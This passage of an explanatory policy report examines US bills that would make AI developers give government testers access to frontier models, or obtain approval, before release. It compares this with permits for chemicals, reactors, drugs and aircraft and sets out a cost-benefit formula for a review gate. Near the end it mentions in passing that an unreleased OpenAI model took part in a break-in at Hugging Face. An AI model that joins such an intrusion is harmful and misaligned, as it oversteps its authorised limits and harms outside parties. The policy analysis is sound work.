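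Under Warner's bill, Lakeside could give the National Security Agency access on 1 September and release Heron on 22 September. The testers would find the problem one day before the launch. The agency could share guidance, but Lakeside would not have to follow it. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the bill requires access but not approval or any safeguards.

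If Lakeside skipped that step, the attorney general would give it seven days to comply by withdrawing Heron and then granting access. If it did not comply, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about a minute. If Lakeside had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model, so it could not comply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lakeside could publish its report and release Heron on 1 September without any government testing. Officials who later learned about the flaw could suspend the model, but only if they judged that it created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid might meet that threshold, but Lakeside would probably argue that a working attack on one program falls far short of it.

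### What has happened to the bills?

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

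| Proposal | Main idea | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Senate talks led by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Duty to prevent harm, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Stalled in late September 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Government access at least 21 days before release | Introduced 21 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Reports, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Introduced July 2026 |
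| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | Safety frameworks, audits and limits on state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy | Sent to committee, September 2025 |
| Maria Cantwell's framework | Measures against catastrophic risks | Framework announced |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Announced 23 September 2026 |

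The Senate talks came closest to a general power to stop a release. Negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer might then have to provide that proof only when officials asked, which would be weaker than requiring approval before every release. Two weeks later, Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties still had no agreement on the bill.

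Warner planned to try a faster route on 24 September by asking the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). His July bill had no cosponsors when AIP, a physics organisation, listed it on its policy news page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators were working that week on a less demanding measure, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by some AI companies.

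Hawley's bill is harsher than Warner's on companies that refuse to take part. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up its testing programme and 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, so the details of any lasting approval process would come later.

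The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026) weighs benefits against catastrophic risk in the same way as the FRONTIER Act, but it relies more on audits. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supports the draft but objects to the audits, telling ArcaMax that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and have it write voluntary standards.

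Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced her framework the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence rather than set when it could be released, and would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

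A federal law could also make a gate less likely. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring outside certification or approval for catastrophic risks before a developer trains or releases a model. Congress could therefore decide against a national approval gate and also prevent California or New York from creating one. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

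The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

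## What do other industries show about promises and permits?

Congress has not required a permit to release an AI system, so nobody can measure what such a rule would prevent or what burdens it would impose. Other industries have a longer record. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have made joint safety promises since the 1980s, and makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors have needed permits for even longer.

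### Chemical companies promised to improve

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

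In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used data from a federal inventory in which factories must report toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

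Companies with unusually dirty plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is good evidence that joining did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that joining slowed it. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction while doing no better than its competitors.

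A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, estimated that members had 69.3% fewer accidents, or about three fewer a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

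Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) suggest in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the same promise could work for accidents and fail for pollution because safety may be in every plant's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

From 2005, members also had to hire outside certifiers. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers checked management practices, which can be excellent even when a company's target is easy to meet. The auditors that AI companies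 agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord could have the same problem, since they will assess internal controls.

Like the chemical companies, AI developers choose their own targets and judge whether they have met them. But the researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report the same chemicals in pounds. AI has no such inventory, so if a company's safety framework made no difference to how dangerous its models were, outsiders would struggle to show it.

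### Nuclear operators had a regulator behind them

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It sends experienced staff to inspect plants and rates each one. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 companies, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, considered the organization highly successful and called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

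The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two worked together, and how slowly. A letter from INPO's president, which the plant's owner forwarded to the NRC (Austin (1988) signed the covering note), gives the dates:

- **December 1984:** INPO finds clear evidence of declining performance and tells the owner's chief executive.
- **December 1985:** INPO gives the plant its lowest rating.
- **October 1986:** INPO inspects again and raises the rating by one step.
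- **31 March 1987:** The NRC orders the plant to shut down because operators have been sleeping on duty.

The NRC had received a report about the sleeping operators only a week before, on 24 March, but INPO had been warning the company for more than two years. Managers had responded to INPO with improvement plans, but they had also been quite defensive. Some operators had also played video games in the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the plant stayed closed for two years and that the NRC found 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties.

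One bad plant doesn't prove that INPO failed, because operators that quietly fixed their problems would not have made the news. INPO's success is also hard to prove, because every US nuclear operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

Critics have worried that the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Secrecy made this harder to judge. When a member of the public asked in 1984 how INPO passed information to the NRC, the agency withheld all or part of 18 documents.

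Like INPO, METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies may find a problem long before any official does but cannot make the company fix it. Competition is the main difference. Most American power companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so an operator lost little by helping another improve. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and have much more to lose by sharing what they know.

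### Drugs need proof before sale

Before 1962, a US company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected an estimated 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's delays spared most American families but not all, because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and about 20,000 Americans took them.

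In October 1962, Congress amended the drug law to require companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA also gained more control over the trials. If the agency was late, the drug stayed off the market, whereas before it would have gone on sale.

#### How many drugs did the law prevent?

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much patients lost under the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, a fall of 60%. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. If that relationship had continued, companies would still have introduced around 40 a year, so he attributed almost the whole fall to the law. He also found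 little sign that the newer drugs were better, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

His estimate depends heavily on that prediction. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had a threefold fall anyway, as Britain did, US regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two (6 ÷ 3), which is still large but much smaller than the full American decline.

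Peltzman's count also weights useless drugs the same as good ones. The 1962 law made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had already allowed. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. Patients lost little if the law kept more drugs like those off the market.

#### What happens near a deadline?

Complaints about slow reviews led Congress to pass another law in 1992, under which companies pay fees and the FDA aims to decide by set dates. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

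In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later severe warning, compared with drugs approved at any other time.

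Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed some of the data. The researchers corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble later. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

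Later research by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush before informal deadlines that no law had set. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, which has only 8.5% of the year's days. Cohen and colleagues linked drugs approved before these informal deadlines to more hospitalisations and deaths.

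An official with 30 days to review an AI model would face the same temptation to approve it just before the deadline, but the evidence would be very different. Researchers testing a drug can give patients a fixed formula and count how many recover or die, whereas a developer can update a model every week, and there may be no agreed test of whether it is dangerous.

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will check them, and it approves this plan along with the device. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorised AI devices by early 2025, three quarters of them in radiology, but none that used generative AI. Such a plan suits a program for finding tumours in scans, because its maker knows what it is supposed to do, but it is harder to write for a general model, whose developer often learns what an update can do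 only after making it.

### Aircraft makers do much of the checking

Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design. Mark and Scher distinguish this step, called type certification, from production certification, which lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design. A manufacturer can also ask the FAA to amend an existing certificate to cover a new version, in which case the agency reviews mainly what has changed. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, a version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967.

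The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA certified the aircraft four months later.

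One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. During testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The agency's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not.

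In October 2018 MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, forced a Lion Air flight into the sea off Indonesia. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, bringing the deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second crash, when most other countries had already done so. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

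The review of the 737 MAX failed because Boeing made a dangerous change late and the people responsible for judging it didn't know about it. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, because the FAA also delegated work throughout the almost 16 years from 2009 to 2025 when US airlines had no major fatal crash.

A regulator of AI would depend on developers in much the same way. OpenAI or Google would usually know about a late change to a model before any official did, and might consider it minor. But aviation has a numerical safety standard that AI lacks. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure by testing parts and calculating how failures combine, but nobody knows how to do this for a model that might help someone design a pathogen.

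### Reactors need permission twice

The US regulator issued separate permits to build and run a reactor, so it could use what it learned during construction. But a power company had to spend most of the money before it knew whether it could switch the reactor on.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the best-known example of what could go wrong. Its owner received a construction permit in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began to require detailed evacuation plans, and in 1983 the local county decided that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to take part in planning for one. The plant received its full operating licence in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed with the state to close it. The plant had cost roughly $6 billion and never operated commercially.

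That year the NRC created a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 but opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The two-permit system therefore cannot have been the only cause of high costs.

#### How much did regulation add?

Few people dispute that US reactors became far more expensive. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the cost per unit of capacity rose 142% between 1971 and 1978, after inflation. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Komanoff also blamed much of the increase on stricter safety standards, but he thought regulators had tightened them because real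 hazards kept turning up in operating reactors. On that view, part of the increase was the cost of making the early designs safe enough.

More recent research attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analyzed US nuclear construction costs and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation could still account for some of the indirect expenses, because a rule that forces a company to redo finished work also raises the cost of supervision.

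Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 nuclear reactors in seven countries and found that costs had fallen in South Korea, where companies also need a licence. South Korea repeatedly built similar designs, while American companies built many different ones and often had to change them during construction. Costs can therefore fall under licensing, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much licensing added to costs in the United States.

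Changing the rules halfway is a risk for AI as well. If a regulator approves a training run and then adds a new test for release, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it can't sell. A reactor, however, takes years to build and stays where it is, so inspectors can visit at each stage and the NRC can close the finished plant. A developer can train a model in months, and a thief can copy it in far less time.

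### Knowing about a danger was not enough

INPO knew about Peach Bottom's problems more than two years before the shutdown, and the FAA had a forecast of more crashes months before the second crash. The plant and the aircraft kept operating because nobody with the power to stop them did so. Thalidomide stayed off the US market because Kelsey could delay the application while she asked for evidence. These cases support giving an AI reviewer the power to hold a release while a serious question is open, even if the normal deadline is short. They also support sending an evaluator's worst findings straight to an official who can act on them.

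The 737 MAX suggests a more specific rule for AI. A developer should have to tell the reviewer about any change it makes after the tests, including ones it thinks are minor, and the reviewer should decide which tests to repeat. This rule does not require a numerical safety standard, because the reviewer only needs to know that the released model differs from the tested one.

The studies of cost are much less applicable to AI. Peltzman's 60% does not account for what was happening in other countries, and Cohen's fourfold increase depends on construction projects whose designs kept changing, so neither can be used as a forecast. A government that introduced an AI gate could at least make the resulting delays easier to measure by publishing the date of every application, question and decision. It would also need to record harmful incidents in the same way for models inside and outside the gate,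 as the chemical inventory did for members and non-members of Responsible Care.

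## Should governments require permission before release?

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed the White House accord, and President Trump said people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people." The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

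The two parties are closer than this suggests. Cruz himself is negotiating a bill that might let the government block unsafe models, and Stan reported in September that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that would require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But a law can require tests and still let the developer ignore the results. Making the developer wait for an official's approval before release is a bigger step.

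### Who should judge the product?

Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, pointed out that the companies promising to regulate themselves are "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history". An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and delaying a model's release could lower the price of those shares.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They called for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. They did not expressly ask for a permit before each release, though a binding standard that a model must meet before release would work much like one. The Republican senator Josh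 Hawley has called, on national-security grounds, for mandatory testing before deployment.

Companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own systems, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that it affects well-meaning people too. But officials may not judge any better. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators". They use this to argue for a halt, not for leaving companies alone.

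Their objection is strong if an official has to approve a system far more capable than the people testing it, but weaker for current models. A reviewer can discover that a filter fails without knowing how to build a better one, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. An official reviewer also loses no revenue by reporting the failure.

Gabriel Weil, writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, would rely on insurers instead. If developers had to buy liability insurance, an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money. Insurers would therefore have a better incentive than officials to judge models accurately, but only for losses up to the policy's limit, which is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

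### Harm that nobody can reverse

Most products go on sale without a permit, and courts punish the seller if something goes wrong. That works when the company can recall the product and compensate the victims. It fails if someone uses a model to start an epidemic, because switching off the model does not stop the infection. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

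The argument for requiring permission before release is much stronger for some releases than for others. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, and most of its mistakes are ordinary ones that courts can handle. Requiring permission makes more sense for published weights, which nobody can recall, and for abilities that a single malicious user could use to cause a disaster.

Some researchers would rather prepare society for dangerous models than try to withhold them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and write that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a policy that depends on restricting access would eventually fail. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption. But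 they accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

Resilience is slow to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Maintainers have also been slow to repair the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software. Permits and resilience are therefore both needed. A permit can hold back a dangerous ability for a while, but the benefit depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime.

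In June 2026, a US official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. A few weeks is long enough to repair some known weaknesses, but not to rebuild old software in thousands of hospitals and water plants.

### Waiting without falling behind

A common rule also removes much of the disadvantage of waiting, since a developer's domestic competitors have to wait too. This addresses the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI have given for weakening their promises.

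Requiring permission before release would reduce what a company gains by skimping on safeguards. Suppose two companies apply on the same day, and the reviewer sends one of them away for three weeks to repair a weak filter. That company would release its model three weeks after the other, whereas without a review it might have released first. Companies would still have a reason to apply early, because if every review takes 45 days, the first applicant can release before its competitors.

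This works only if the reviewer finds the weakness, and only between companies that the law can reach.

### Tests fail in both directions

A dangerous model can pass a test, and a safe one can fail it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) gives a medical example. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

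Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 1% of models would do grave harm, and that a review catches half of these and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

- 10 are dangerous, and the reviewer stops 5 of them and approves the other 5
- 990 are harmless, and the reviewer refuses about 20 of them.

About four in five refusals would therefore be mistakes, and developers would rightly complain about them. Customers might also trust the five dangerous models more because an official had approved them.

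The review can still be worthwhile despite these errors, because one missed catastrophe can do far more harm than 20 wrongful refusals. A refusal is also usually temporary, since the developer can add safeguards and apply again. But approval does not prove that a model is safe, so monitoring should continue afterward.

### Delay also holds back good uses

Each day of review delays a model's benefits, some of which protect people. When Anthropic had to disable Mythos 5 in June 2026, people using it to find and fix software flaws also lost access, and the first to regain it waited two weeks.

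A permission requirement could avoid most of this drawback by letting selected defenders use a model while officials review it for general release. Choosing these defenders is difficult. An open-source volunteer may maintain software that thousands of companies depend on, but officials are less likely to select that volunteer than a bank.

Medical benefits are harder to release early, because nobody knows in advance which researcher will find the valuable use. If a model would help someone discover a drug, a 30-day review could delay the drug by 30 days. The delay may well be shorter in practice, because clinical trials take years and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, are often the bottleneck in medicine. In their view, people who want cures sooner should also work on faster ways of testing drugs.

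If a required review delays each new model's release by 30 days, and developers keep training during the reviews, users stay about 30 days behind where they would have been. The delay grows only if reviews get longer or if developers wait for one decision before starting the next model.

### When does a gate pay for itself?

A simple sum shows how these arguments trade off against each other. A gate is worth having for a particular model if:

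***q* × *s* × *H* > *D* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B***

The left side is the harm the gate prevents on average, and the right side is what it costs:

- *q* is the chance that the model would do grave harm
- *s* is the share of such models that the review catches
- *H* is the size of the harm
- *D* is the number of days of delay
- *b* is the benefit lost each day
- *f* is the rate at which reviewers wrongly refuse harmless models
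- *B* is the cost of a wrongful refusal.

Take some invented numbers. The chance of grave harm is 1%, the review catches half of such models, and the harm would be $100 billion. The gate then prevents an average of:

1% × 50% × $100 billion = $500 million

The review takes 30 days and each day costs $10 million, so the delay costs $300 million. Reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of harmless models, at a cost of $5 billion each:

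99% × 2% × $5 billion = $99 million

The gate costs $399 million in total, which is $101 million less than the harm it prevents. If the review catches only 30% of dangerous models, it prevents $300 million of harm, which is $99 million less than the gate costs. With everything else unchanged, the review has to catch about 40% for the gate to break even.

Small changes in the other numbers can also reverse the result:

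| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $399 million | Gains $101 million |
| Review catches 30% | $300 million | $399 million | Loses $99 million |
| Review takes 45 days, as in Warner's September bill | $500 million | $549 million | Loses $49 million |
| Review takes 14 days | $500 million | $239 million | Gains $261 million |
| Reviewers wrongly refuse 5% | $500 million | $548 million | Loses $48 million |
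| Chance of grave harm is 0.5% | $250 million | $400 million | Loses $150 million |
| Harm would be $1 trillion | $5 billion | $399 million | Gains $4.6 billion |

The table treats each change separately, but a longer review would probably catch more dangerous models. A 45-day review would break even if it caught about 55% of them instead of 50%. Warner's extra 15 days would therefore be worthwhile if they improved the tests even modestly, but not if they only lengthened the wait for testing.

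The figure of $10 million a day is about right for a large developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that expects a new model to add 5% would lose about $7 million for each day of delay, and its customers would also lose something. The $5 billion figure for a wrongful refusal is much more pessimistic, because at $10 million a day it amounts to keeping a harmless model off the market for 500 days. If the developer could fix the problem or win an appeal within 60 days, a wrongful refusal would cost $600 million, and the last term of the sum would fall from $99 million to about $12 million.

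*s* should include only dangerous models that the developer's own tests would have missed or whose test results the developer would have ignored, since the developer would have stopped the others without the gate. *q* is the chance that a model is dangerous among those under review, rather than among all AI models. If a cheap screening test lets nearly all the harmless models through, *q* is higher among those that remain, and a full review is more likely to be worthwhile.

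Nobody knows the value of *q* or *H*. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That could produce a defensible range for *H*, but not the probability that a particular model will cause the disaster. People who think extinction is a real possibility will also find the calculation irrelevant, because almost any value of *q* would then justify the delay. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs, such as a 14-day and a 45-day review, than for deciding whether to require permission at all.

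### Do large companies gain?

A permit requirement can protect companies that already have permits from competition. Suppose preparing for a review costs $5 million. This is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, but 1% for one that earns $500 million. The smaller company may also have only one important model, so a long review could leave it with nothing new to sell.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends obligations that are proportionate to the risk and not so burdensome that they curb innovation. It treats thresholds as the standard way to do this. Belfield argued in 2024 that a high compute threshold would largely solve the problem, because only a few very rich companies could afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. Compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spent on development.

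This reply is weaker now that developers can train a frontier model with less compute than Belfield expected, because a permission requirement has to cover smaller companies or miss some dangerous models. The government could pay for the testing, which would help with the $5 million cost but wouldn't shorten the wait.

Developers of open models could lose more from a permission requirement than developers of closed ones. A hosted model can pass a review because of its filters, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove its filters. A strict regulator might therefore approve a closed model and refuse an open one with the same abilities. That would be sensible given the risk, but it would leave more of the market to closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such policies partly because of this concentration. If society depends on a few models,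 one flaw can affect everyone who uses them, so these policies can also add risk.

### Could officials abuse the power?

Opponents of a permission requirement can point to what the US government did without one. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed to Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A normal licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said this kind of letter does not need their approval. He denied that the letter resulted from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process.

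The legal basis was also doubtful. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had stated in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. No earlier order of this kind had covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

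The letter came after Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the decision, but the government published so little of its reasoning that outsiders cannot rule it out. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted such decisions insulated from "impulse and political favoritism". MacKenzie reports in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* that Carson still thought the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations. Anthropic took much the same position about its own product.

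A statute could prevent some of this abuse by requiring published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Cruz wants a role for "independent judges", and the Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. These protections would do little if officials could still block a release with an export-control letter.

Even a well-written permit law gives officials influence over developers that an emergency power does not. An emergency order is public and unusual, and the government has to defend it. Under a permit system, every developer needs approval from the same office several times a year, and the office can punish one of them just by being slow. An executive who expects to apply in March may decide not to criticise the government in February. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would prevent this, but some models are too dangerous to approve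 that way, and for those the risk of favouritism remains.

### Models that stay inside the company

A requirement to get permission before release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. Even strict proposals can have this gap. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) analyses approval rules for training a model, publishing its weights and giving customers access through the developer's servers, but not for use by the developer's own staff. A rule on training would at least apply before staff could use the model.

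Requiring permission only before release could make the problem worse. If a review takes 45 days, the developer's staff have exclusive access to the new model for another 45 days, and they can use it to build the next one. A company that expects a refusal may not apply, and may keep its best model for its own research. The unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face would not have needed permission under such a rule.

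This is a good argument against requiring permission only at release, but not for dropping the requirement altogether. The September letter to Senate leaders also called for more scrutiny of internal use. Requiring permission for internal use would be harder to enforce, because officials would need to know what a company's engineers are doing with an unfinished model. Evaluators with access to the company, like those from METR at Anthropic, could tell them.

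### If China does not wait

Cruz's objection about China applies to any rule that binds only American companies. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek's R1 came out just over four months after OpenAI first released a comparable reasoning model, o1-preview. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

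A pause in training would cost American developers a month of this lead for every month it lasted, but they could go on training during a review before release. With a seven-month lead and a 45-day review, American models would still reach the public about five and a half months before comparable Chinese ones, and the gap would not shrink with each new model. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a long pause, but a much weaker one to a short review.

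The more difficult problem is that leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. If an American reviewer stops a model that could help someone build a weapon, the review may only delay the harm, because an open model with the same ability could appear seven months later and no American official could withdraw it.

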